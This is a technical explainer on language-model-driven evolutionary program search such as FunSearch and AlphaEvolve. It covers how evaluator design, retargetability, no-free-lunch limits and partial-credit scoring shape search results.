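# Evolutionary program search with language models and automatic evaluators

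## How the search works

Evolutionary program search with a language model is a method for finding computer programs that do well on a measurable task. The model writes a program, a second program runs and scores it, and the highest-scoring programs go back to the model as material for its next attempt. The best-known systems are FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind. Mathematicians have used them to look for unusually large or dense objects, and engineers have used them to look for scheduling rules and faster code.

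The scoring program is the evaluator. The language model is the proposer, and each program it writes is a proposal. Scored programs collect in an archive, which at the start holds little more than a seed program that a person wrote. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The system draws one or more parent programs from the archive, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt, often with their scores and some instructions.
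3. The proposer writes a new program, or a list of edits to a parent.
4. The evaluator runs the result and computes a score. Programs that crash, run out of time or return something invalid usually drop out here.
5. The new program enters the archive with its score, and the loop starts again.

FunSearch keeps the model's weights frozen throughout the search. It stores the results in the archive and passes them to the model only through the prompt.

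### Genetic programming and the first language-model version

The loop is decades older than language models. In genetic programming, a branch of evolutionary computation, a population of programs goes through repeated rounds of selection and random change. Mutation replaces a random piece of a program with another random piece, and crossover swaps pieces between two parents. A person has to write the rules for these edits, which takes much of the labour.

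The FunSearch team wrote such a set of rules for comparison, and the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes them. The code parses a program, picks a random place in it and inserts a new variable set to the result of a random operation. The operation comes from a list of arithmetic operators and common numerical functions such as the logarithm, the maximum and the median. The code also deletes each existing operation with probability 0.1 and sometimes swaps one operator or argument for another. The team already knew good solutions when it tuned the rules and tried to make those solutions reachable, but it still kept finding operations that it had to add by hand.

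Lehman, Jain and colleagues point out in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) that a small change to code often breaks it or turns it into something else, whereas a small change to a neural network's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly. Human programmers cope by making several changes that fit together, which random edits almost never do. They therefore replaced the mutation rule with a 300-million-parameter language model trained on code changes from GitHub. Given a file and a short message describing the intended change, the model predicts the edit a programmer would have made.

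*Evolution through Large Models* compared random mutation with a language model on a small function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The function contained up to five bugs, of which the first four were misnamed variables and the fifth was a wrong divisor. Each method had to repair every bug in one step. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five present it failed in every one of 100,000 trials. The language model could repair all five. The test suits a model trained on programmers' fixes because programmers often make and fix such mistakes, but most code worth evolving suits such a model too.

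The main experiment evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots out of masses and springs, scored by how far the robot travels in a simulator. Lehman and colleagues stored the robots in a MAP-Elites archive, a grid whose axes are traits that a person chooses. Here the traits were height, width and mass, each divided into twelve steps, for a total of 1,728 cells. Each cell holds one robot, and a new robot enters if its cell is empty or if it travels farther than the robot already there. A tall, thin robot can therefore survive even if it is slow, because it competes only with robots of similar height, width and mass. The search picks parents at random from the occupied cells. Each run made 1,024,000 evaluations from one hand-written starting robot, and the runs from nearly all the starting designs filled the grid.

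Lehman and colleagues stress that the model had seen no programs for this robot simulator in training. It had seen a great deal of Python, though, and its edits worked better after the researchers rewrote the robot-building interface to look like ordinary Python code.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch applied the same loop to open problems in mathematics, most prominently the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length *n*, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to the zero vector in arithmetic modulo 3 (where 2 + 1 = 0). Geometrically, no three lie on a line. The problem is to find the largest such collection. In dimension 2 there are nine vectors, and the largest cap set has four. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) note in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that mathematicians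 know the exact answer only up to dimension 6. In dimension 8 there are 6,561 vectors, and a brute-force search would have to consider something like 3 to the power 1,600 possibilities.

FunSearch has the language model write one small part of a program that builds a cap set, rather than the cap set itself. A person supplies the rest of the program as fixed code, called the skeleton. For this problem, the skeleton is a greedy procedure that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that does not complete a forbidden triple, until no more vectors fit. The model writes the priority function, which takes a vector and returns a number. Because the skeleton checks the rule at every step, even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set, though a small one.

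The seed is a function that returns the same number for every vector. If the greedy procedure breaks ties in dictionary order, it collects exactly the 2ⁿ vectors made of 0s and 1s in dimension *n*. In dimension 2 that gives four vectors, which is already optimal, but in dimension 8 it gives 256, which the search can improve on.

For each prompt, the system draws two priority functions from the archive, sorts them by score, and renames the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1. Below them it places the function header for version 2, and the model fills in the body. The model was Codey, a code-writing relative of Google's PaLM 2. Seeing two functions, the model can pick up what changed between them or combine their ideas. Romera-Paredes and colleagues got better results with two functions than with one, but adding more helped little.

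FunSearch's archive consists of islands, separate populations that start from the same seed and evolve separately. Using several populations guards against the search getting stuck when none of the programs in one population is an easy edit away from a better one. Islands preserve variety by keeping lineages apart, whereas MAP-Elites does so by sorting programs according to chosen traits. Every four hours, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

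Within an island, the system groups together programs that get identical scores on every test input. It then picks group *i*, with average score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{m \bmod N}{N}\right),$$

where *m* is the number of programs on the island and $T_0$ and $N$ are constants. When the "temperature" *T* is high, weak groups still get a fair chance. As the island fills, *T* falls and the choice narrows to the best, until *m* reaches a multiple of $N$ and *T* jumps back up. Inside the chosen group, shorter programs are likelier picks.

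Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search 140 times, and only four runs found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8, larger than any previously known in that dimension. At that rate, it takes about 24 runs to have an even chance of finding one, so a handful of failed runs is weak evidence that a target cannot be reached. For a related problem that took about two million proposals, the team estimated a cost of $800 to $1,400 per experiment at cloud prices.

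The search produced a program rather than just a list of vectors, so the researchers could read it. They noticed that the winning function compares entries at mirrored positions in the vector, and used this to work out an explicit construction by hand.

Reading the code mattered even more on a companion problem, which concerns how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. Mathematicians measure this with a constant called the capacity, and the best proven lower bound had stood at 2.2180. FunSearch raised it to 2.2184 by evolving a priority function for a related kind of object, an admissible set. The researchers then saw that the evolved function treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, which made the space far smaller, and the bound went up to 2.2202. Most of the gain came after a person had looked at the code and changed the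 search. (The best upper bound is 2.756, so the true value remains wide open.)

### What AlphaEvolve changed

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of ten or twenty lines. AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. The user puts comment markers around the blocks that the search may change, and the rest of the code serves as the skeleton. The proposer normally returns a diff, which lists passages to find in the file and the text that should replace each one, so it can change a few lines without rewriting the whole program.

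The original version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, produced most of the proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones. The prompts can also hold much more information than FunSearch's. They can include scores, program output, equations and whole research papers, along with instructions that the model writes for itself and that evolve in a separate archive. With stronger models, the search needs thousands of proposals, compared with millions for FunSearch.

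FunSearch needed an evaluator that finished within about twenty minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, to evaluate a single proposal. To avoid wasting that time on weak proposals, users can arrange tests in order of difficulty, so that a proposal that does badly on an early test never reaches the later ones. The evaluator may also return several scores. Novikov and colleagues report that extra scores often help even when the user cares about only one of them. They guess that including programs that excel in different ways makes the prompts more varied, which leads to more varied proposals.

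The archive uses ideas from both MAP-Elites and islands. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper about speeding up computation on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of the traits in which such an archive keeps its programs varied.

The result that drew the most attention was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, found by a search procedure that AlphaEvolve produced. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice over, takes 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 existed, but they cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices, which is what makes a saving on small ones valuable. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for instance,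 it placed 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, all touching it, and the previous record was 592.

At Google, the search produced a scheduling rule a few lines long that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also made a core routine used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

At first, only insiders could use AlphaEvolve. *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* (Gibney, 2025) reported that Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind called it too resource-intensive to make freely available on the company's servers in May 2025. Google Cloud opened a private preview that December and released the system to all its customers on 9 July 2026. By then it had more uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, a 30% cut in one class of DNA-sequencing errors,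 and a 20% reduction in the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage. Google Cloud's product documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, lists FunSearch as "legacy". It advises against using AlphaEvolve for problems that already have exact solvers, and it requires users to start with working code.

*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists two inputs that a customer must supply, a seed program and an evaluator. Google's service sends proposals to the evaluator, which runs on the customer's side, and gets scores back. To change the goal of the search, the customer may only need to edit a local script. The payment company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 proposals in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. The retailer Coolblue cut the error of its demand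 forecasts by more than 5% in just 200 iterations.

### Search mode

For many mathematical problems, the evaluator is so fast that the language model becomes the bottleneck. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a 50-vertex graph with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. A conventional program starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, keeps the change if the graph improves, and repeats. It can test enormous numbers of graphs in the time a model takes to write one program.

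Searching among programs that *generate* graphs partly makes up for this. The best graph here, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular and can be generated by a short program. The many mediocre graphs where an edge-by-edge search gets stuck may have no such short program, so a search among programs tends to avoid them. But when scoring takes very little compute, a search that tries candidates much faster is hard to beat.

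In search mode, the evolved program is a search procedure that looks for the object instead of building it directly. It runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds. The evaluator gives it the best construction found so far and scores it by the best one it can reach before time is up. A single slow call to the language model can therefore start a computation that tries millions of candidates. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode wherever they wanted a good construction and did not mind how it was found. Their study covered 67 problems, and in most cases the system rediscovered the best known solution.

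Under this regime, the evolving programs are procedures for improving a solution. Early on, the procedures that score best make big gains from a poor start. Later, the best ones refine a nearly optimal solution, and the final record often comes from a chain of procedures, each starting where the previous one stopped. The finished object is easy to check, but the chain that produced it is much harder to read than FunSearch's short priority functions. Georgiev and colleagues switched to what they call generalizer mode when they wanted something readable. In this mode, one program must solve the problem for every size and is scored on a range of sizes. This is harder, but one of the resulting constructions inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, a co-author of the study.

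Search mode also makes it hard to tell how much each part of the system contributed to a record construction. The model chooses a method, selection decides which methods survive, and a large amount of ordinary computation then produces the construction.

### Two open questions

In a diagram in the AlphaEvolve paper, the human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". If the division is that clean, a new evaluator should be enough to redirect the search, but users' reports differ. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours, on average, to set up a problem, while the specialists studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. It is therefore unclear whether a new evaluator redirects the search by itself or only seems to because someone has also adjusted the rest of the setup.

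Accounts differ on how much the language model contributes to the search's success. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believed that FunSearch's model made little use of the problem's context, and saw it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. On that view, the success is due mostly to the evaluator, the archive and the person who wrote the skeleton. Novikov and colleagues, who used much stronger models, say that the models' knowledge of the world replaces hand-written mutation rules.

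A case from the cloud release shows how hard it can be to separate what the search discovered from what the language model already knew. A laboratory at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that model how death rates rise with age. After about 500 evaluations, it arrived at the Kannisto model, a formula published in the 1990s. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius say it did so "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The formula may not have been in the prompt, but it was very likely in the published text Gemini was trained on. The score would be the same whether the evaluator led the search to the formula or Gemini already knew it.

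## What it would mean to redirect the search cleanly

A route planner is easy to redirect because it can find a route to a new destination with no other change to the software. In the post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) generalizes from such cases. He describes general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The range need not cover every problem, since no efficient procedure could solve them all.

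Wentworth calls such a process retargetable, because a user can redirect it by passing in a different goal. Search procedures also use this property internally. A planner searching for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different endpoint.

### A formal version

Turner and Tadepalli define retargetability mathematically in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They aimed to show that AI systems with this property would, for most goals, tend to keep their options open and gain power, but the definition applies to any procedure with an adjustable setting.

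Let $f(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in the set $X$ when its setting is $\theta$. The setting might be a list of rewards, one for each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set $A$ to a set $B$ if there is a single way of shuffling the setting, $\phi$, such that for every $\theta$

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta) > f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

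In words, whenever the procedure favours $A$, the shuffle makes it favour $B$.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die immediately to a ghost ($A$), or survive and reach a cherry or an apple ($B$). Suppose the rewards are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. A player that maximizes reward chooses death, but if the rewards for death and the cherry are swapped, the same player chooses the cherry. A "stubborn" player that chooses death whatever the rewards is not retargetable.

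A player that picks among the three outcomes at random counts as retargetable from $A$ to $B$. It lands in $B$ two times out of three under every setting, so it never favours $A$ and the condition holds trivially. The definition suits an argument about which outcomes are likely, but redirecting a search requires more, because the random player meets the definition while ignoring the goal.

A second example is closer to program search. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which rewards are rare and the player has to get past traps to find them. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli point out that changing the item rewards therefore cannot retarget it to another room, since a reward the agent never encounters cannot affect what it learns. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword, can be retargeted.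 If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the agent stays for the key, and if the two values are swapped, it leaves for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable because they can reach more outcomes.

An evaluator in program search has the same limit as those rewards. It can favour one program over another only if the proposer writes both.

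### A working test

A practical test for program search is to change only the evaluator and see whether the search does comparably well on the new goal. The proposer, the prompt, the budget and the seed program, including its skeleton, stay fixed.

FunSearch's cap set program shows how much the choice of new goal matters. Its skeleton adds vectors to a set until no more fit. If the evaluator rewarded small sets instead of large ones, the search would look for the smallest cap sets that cannot be extended. That is a sensible problem, and nothing else would have to change. A search with an evaluator that rewarded dense graphs would fail whatever code the language model wrote, because the skeleton can only build sets of vectors.

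"Comparably well" also needs a standard, since a cap set's size and a scheduler's efficiency have no common unit. The most useful standard is a second run on the new goal in which a person has also adapted the prompt, seed and skeleton. If the run with only a new evaluator does nearly as well, changing the evaluator was enough. Both kinds of run need many repetitions, since only four of FunSearch's 140 runs found the record cap set.

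The prompt includes programs and scores from the archive, which will and should change with the evaluator, so holding the prompt fixed can only mean keeping the same instructions. But if those instructions describe the old goal, they will misdirect the proposer. The strict form of the test therefore needs instructions that mention neither goal. A looser form lets the sentence that states the goal change along with the evaluator, and a search could easily pass this form but fail the strict one.

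### Where the plans come from

Wentworth's earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed making an AI system safe by finding the search process inside the trained network and setting its goal directly. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that search takes a lot of computation, so a network would have to rely mostly on heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the options. A system limited to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and pick the best, but then "most of the action is in which plans were generated", and changing the rule that picks among them would not necessarily help.

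Shah was discussing processes that may or may not exist inside a network. The objection fits FunSearch and AlphaEvolve even better, because they explicitly separate the component that writes candidates from the one that ranks them.

Wentworth replied that good search algorithms do not work by guessing whole plans and checking them. A\*, a standard method for finding routes, extends partial routes. It picks the next one to extend by adding the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left. Shah answered that this estimate is a heuristic, so anyone who changes the goal has to change the heuristic too, and heuristics are often very specific to the goal.

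Wentworth had two answers to that. First, a general method can produce heuristics automatically. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls makes the problem easy, since the solution is then a straight line, and the length of that line is a usable estimate of the distance left. This method, called relaxation, works for any destination. Second, heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar does well to pick a free time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema.

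Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even if they could fully read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it possible and cited a colleague whose tasks over a couple of years ranged from finding housing for 13 people on two days' notice to shipping books abroad by Christmas. By the end of the exchange, Shah accepted that a trained system could contain a reusable search process of the kind Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to depend more on tuning to their training domains.

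Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Its search through possible moves would work for any goal, but much of its strength comes from heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If the goal became having as many pawns as possible, those heuristics would no longer help, and the endgame table, which stores the correct result for positions with few pieces left, would have to be recomputed. (Taken literally, the commenter's goal is the maximum number of pawns a player *ever* has, which is trivial because players start with eight and can't gain any. Keeping as many as possible until move 40 would be a better example.) The commenter expected good heuristics to multiply the speed of a search, as a proper sorting algorithm does compared with shuffling a list until it happens to be in order. If so, a search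 that loses its heuristics may be too slow to be useful.

Wentworth's replies help program search less than they help route planning. The outer loop of program search does guess whole programs and check them, and Wentworth concedes in a comment on *What's General-Purpose Search* that guessing scales very badly as problems grow and is fine only for small subproblems. More importantly, A\* uses the destination both to decide when to stop and to compute the estimate that guides every step. The colleague with the odd jobs likewise knew what each job was. When someone changes only the evaluator in a program search, the new goal reaches the proposer indirectly, through scores and surviving programs. Even a proposer that could work out good heuristics for the new goal cannot do so until it can identify that goal.

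The point about environments does carry over. Much of what a language model has learned about code, such as how to sort a list or exploit a symmetry, is useful for many goals. If the search relies mostly on this general knowledge, a new evaluator may be enough to redirect it. If the model is instead recalling good solutions to one particular problem, it resembles Stockfish with its endgame table. Experiments that replace the model with something weaker can measure how much it contributes.

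### Classical optimizers have the same weakness

No optimizer handles every goal equally well, so it would be unfair to hold program search to that standard. Hill climbing, for example, accepts any scoring function, but a person first has to choose how to represent a candidate and what counts as a small step. Searching for graphs by adding or removing one edge at a time works well for a goal like having many edges, because each step changes the score a little. It works poorly for a goal like symmetry, because changing one edge of a highly symmetrical graph usually ruins the symmetry. The FunSearch team had the same problem with its hand-written mutation rules.

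A fair comparison therefore also fixes the classical optimizer's representation and step rule. The remaining difference is that anyone can tell which changes a step rule allows by reading it, while a language model's proposal distribution is hard to inspect.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no method of search does best on all goals. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and let $f$ be a function that gives each candidate a score. Let $d_m$ be the sequence of scores that a search sees in its first $m$ evaluations, not counting repeats. Then for any two search algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

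$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible scoring function. Averaged over all of them, every algorithm performs the same.

For example, with three programs and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible evaluators. A search that tries two programs gets one of four results: 0 then 0, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, or 1 then 1. Each result occurs for exactly two of the eight evaluators, even if the search uses the first score to choose the second program. When all eight evaluators are equally likely, one program's score gives no information about the others, so hill climbing finds high scores no faster than hill descending does.

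So if a search beats random guessing on one set of goals, it must do worse than random guessing on the rest, and no system can pass the working test for every conceivable evaluator. This conclusion is weak because almost all of the functions in the sum are patternless tables of scores that nobody would want to optimize. One algorithm might still beat another on every goal people care about. The theorem also counts only evaluations, so it doesn't show which method takes less time or money.

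Wolpert and Macready describe what makes an algorithm succeed as a match between the algorithm and the problems it faces. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting each scoring function, then the chance of seeing a given sequence of scores is

$$P(d_m \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a)\,P(f).$$

An algorithm does well when it gives good sequences on the functions that are likely to come up. Structure in the problems helps only if the algorithm suits that particular structure. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, produced algorithms that suit the versions researchers care about. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on automated algorithm design, notes that one algorithm can be better than another overall in narrower classes of problem.

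*A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) describes a search in which a language model proposes a program's structure and a numerical optimizer tunes the parameters. The paper places this method outside the theorem's strict setting partly because the model has a prior from pretraining and receives rich feedback beyond the scores. The feedback is the better reason, because an error message or a description of the goal carries information about the scoring function that the scores do not. The prior changes which goals the model is good at, but a model that receives only scores is still a search algorithm in Wolpert and Macready's sense, because they extended the proof to algorithms that choose at random.

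*A Hybrid Nested Harness* predicts that the method is useful when, among other conditions, a nearly optimal structure resembles something in the training data. If so, redirecting the search would be easiest when the new goal is also familiar. The paper reports cases where the method only performed as well as other methods, but tuning the parameters had little to add in those cases, so they do not test this prediction.

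*Odds Law* (2026) extends the theorem to systems that call a problem-solver many times and check its answers. Averaged over all problem families, no such system is more reliable than the solver alone. On real problems, these systems help when the checks are informative and the solver's errors vary. They do this by using information already in the solver and the checker.

### How much selection can add

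Some simple mathematics makes Shah's objection precise. Suppose that the proposer writes programs independently, with no feedback, and that each has probability $p$ of being good enough. The chance of at least one success in $n$ proposals is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

and the average wait for the first success is $1/p$ proposals. With $p$ equal to one in a million, a million proposals succeed about 63% of the time and two million about 86%.

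Now suppose the evaluator picks the best of $n$ independent proposals. It can pick a program only if the proposer wrote it at least once. So if the proposer writes programs of some kind with probability $q$, the winner is of that kind with probability at most $nq$. Selection can therefore make any outcome at most $n$ times more likely, a gain of at most $\log_2 n$ bits, where each bit doubles the probability. For two million programs, roughly the number in one of FunSearch's experiments, the limit is about 21 bits.

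Choosing the best of two million proposals supplies at most 21 bits of information, which is little compared with what it takes to specify a program. A function of 300 characters, with about 100 choices for each, is one of about 2¹⁹⁹³ possible texts. A search does not need all 1,993 bits, because many of those texts would do the job equally well. But if only one text in 2²⁰⁰ is good enough, the search needs 200 bits, and the proposal distribution has to supply at least 179 of them.

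More sampling brings diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 proposals will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of two million about 5.0.

Two hypothetical proposers, each with a budget of 100,000 proposals, illustrate what this means for retargeting. One is a specialist whose training data happened to contain many programs close to a solution of the old goal. The other is a generalist, equally good at the old goal and the new one.

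| Proposer and goal | Chance per proposal | Average wait | Chance of success within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, old goal | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| Specialist, new goal | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1% |
| Generalist, either goal | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 63% |

On the old goal alone, the specialist looks like a much better choice than the generalist. After the evaluator changes, the specialist almost always fails, even if the new evaluator is flawless, while the generalist does as well as before. Making up for the specialist's loss by sampling alone would take 10,000 times as many proposals, or about 13 extra bits of selection.

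Allowing a large number of proposals can hide such a loss. With 50 million proposals, the specialist would succeed more than 99% of the time on either goal and appear to pass the test. Success on the new goal would still take 10,000 times as many proposals on average, so a fair test has to record how many proposals each success took.

### Why feedback breaks the accounting

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, earlier results change what the model writes next, so there is no single $p$ for the whole search.

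Suppose the specialist's chance of reaching the new goal is one in 10 million because it needs two steps. It writes a halfway program once in 1,000 proposals and finds the needed improvement to that program once in 10,000. Without feedback, both have to happen in the same proposal. If the evaluator gives the halfway program a higher score and the archive keeps it, the specialist can take the steps one at a time. The average wait then falls from 10 million proposals to 11,000 (1,000 plus 10,000), and the specialist almost always succeeds within its budget of 100,000.

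One round of choosing the best of $n$ independent proposals can add at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 13 bits for 11,000 proposals. This search gained 23 bits, which is possible because gains add up when each round starts from the winner of the last. The bug-repair test in *Evolution through Large Models* required every repair in one step, so gains could not accumulate, which is partly why random mutation did so badly there.

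Feedback can also make the search worse. If a program scores highly but the model cannot easily improve it, later prompts will keep leading the model back to it, and finding a better program may take longer than with independent sampling. If many programs have the same score, the evaluator cannot guide the search among them, and the model's own tendencies can determine which way the search drifts.

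Feedback also makes it impossible to credit a fixed number of bits to the proposer and the rest to the evaluator. The specialist has a one-in-10,000 chance of finishing the job only because the evaluator kept the right halfway program, and the evaluator could keep it only because the model had written it. The same proposer fails on the new goal if the evaluator rewards only finished solutions, but succeeds if it also rewards the halfway program. An attempt at retargeting may therefore fail because of the new evaluator, even if that evaluator recognizes every correct solution.

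## Writing an evaluator that gives partial credit

A pass-or-fail evaluator cannot reward a partly correct program, because it gives every failure the same score. A graded score ranks the failures, so the archive can keep the better ones for the proposer to build on.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and each proposal has a 0.1 chance of supplying any given missing step. The seed program has none of the steps. The search always edits its best program so far and replaces it only when a proposal scores higher.

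With a pass-or-fail score, no partial solution ever replaces the seed, so a single proposal must supply all ten steps. The chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, and the average wait is ten billion proposals. If the score counts steps instead, each step stays in place once a proposal has supplied it. The chance that a given step is still missing after $t$ proposals is $0.9^t$, and the average wait for all ten is

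$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left[1-\left(1-0.9^{t}\right)^{10}\right]\approx 28.$$

Real edits also break things. If each proposal has a 0.1 chance of breaking each step already in place, the average wait doubles to about 56 proposals, still far below ten billion. Even a coarse score shortens the wait a lot. If edits break nothing but the evaluator gives partial credit at only one point, when five particular steps are all in place, the average wait is about 160,000 proposals.

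The example assumes that the evaluator can detect each step separately and that every step brings the program closer to success. The hard part of designing an evaluator is finding a score for which both assumptions roughly hold.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch works best when, among other conditions, the evaluator returns a score that measures improvement rather than a binary signal. They give maximum satisfiability as an example of a suitable problem. It asks for true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, so the number of satisfied clauses is a natural graded score. They considered theorem proving unsuitable because they saw no clear way to score an unfinished proof.

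### Measuring the distance to success

Many yes-or-no questions have a graded version. One of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave to AlphaEvolve asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. The number of touching pairs is a poor score for guiding the search, because two cylinders that nearly touch count the same as two that are far apart, and almost every small movement leaves the count unchanged.

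Two such cylinders touch exactly when their central axes are a distance of 2 apart. Georgiev and colleagues therefore minimized

$$\sum_{i<j}\bigl(2-d_{ij}\bigr)^2,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the axes of cylinders $i$ and $j$. The sum is zero only if every pair touches, and nearly every small movement changes it. AlphaEvolve brought it down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, which is close enough for known methods to turn the arrangement into a rigorous proof. Earlier researchers had already found two solutions, which took about four months and one month of processor time. Georgiev and colleagues say that the distance score worked faster and better than a count, though they give no figures for a run with the count.

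With eight cylinders, the search could not get the sum below 0.003. An arrangement of $n$ cylinders is described by $4n-6$ numbers and must meet $n(n-1)/2$ touching conditions. Seven cylinders give 22 numbers and 21 conditions, but eight give 26 numbers and 28 conditions, so a solution for eight would be a coincidence. The stalled search fits that argument, and it is much more informative than the run of failures a pass/fail evaluator would have returned.

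The record arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions came from a similar change. The evaluator fixed the number of spheres in advance and added up how far they overlapped, rather than counting how many the program could fit. A total of zero meant success.

The same approach could help with some problems in HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems that Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. Some ask for an object that nobody has found, such as a Hadamard matrix of a size for which none is known. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The benchmark's checker returns only pass or fail, but a search could score a grid by how far its pairs of rows are from agreeing in half of their positions.

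Other questions are hard to score with partial credit. Most HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a constant, and the checker compares the formula's value with the known digits, usually to 20 places. Counting the matching digits would not give a useful graded score, because a formula can match six digits by coincidence and have nothing in common with the right one. Improving such a formula would not lead to the right one.

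### Scores that the search cannot climb

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve does best with a smooth score that it can improve step by step, and sometimes does poorly without one. They do not say which of their 67 problems show this, and many of the failures are hard to interpret because what the search was looking for may not exist. The most useful failures are those where the search missed something mathematicians had already found.

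The clearest of these is the Erdős discrepancy problem. It asks for a long sequence of 1s and −1s in which the running total of all the terms stays between −2 and 2, as does the running total of every second term, every third term, and so on. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. The score was the length of the initial stretch that met this condition, plus a fraction that depended on how badly the next term failed. AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before progress slowed. With a hint about the kind of sequence to try, it reached 380.

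This score gave plenty of partial credit. A likely reason for the failure is that an early choice can cause problems hundreds of terms later, so a sequence that is good for 380 terms need not resemble the start of one that is good for 1,160. However, the hint nearly doubled the length with no change to the evaluator, so the score was not the only limit.

AlphaEvolve also fell short on a problem that asked it to place *n* squares inside a unit square without overlap and make the sum of their side lengths as large as possible. The evaluator scored any overlap, however small, as minus infinity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known arrangements for seven values of *n* but missed them for some larger ones. For a different set of packing problems, the evaluator applied a penalty that grew with the overlap, and the search beat the records for 11 and 12 hexagons inside a larger hexagon and for 11 cubes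 inside a larger cube. The problems differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the graded penalty helped. Georgiev and colleagues also had to set the penalty high enough that no arrangement with overlaps could be a local optimum, because the search can settle on an invalid answer if the penalty is too low.

A small remaining error does not mean that a solution is near. In the "happy ending" problem, AlphaEvolve searched for $2^{k-2}+1$ points in the plane, with no three on a line and no *k* forming a convex polygon. The evaluator counted these polygons. AlphaEvolve got the count down to one for every *k* up to 8, including the cases up to 6, where mathematicians have proved that zero is impossible.

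Partial credit can also steer the search toward a trivial answer. Sidorenko's conjecture is an inequality about how often small patterns occur in a network, and uniform networks satisfy it with equality. If the score measures how close the inequality is to failing, a search for a counterexample will favor uniform networks, because they come as close as possible without violating it. Georgiev and colleagues therefore penalized nearly uniform networks. The search still found no counterexample, and there may be none.

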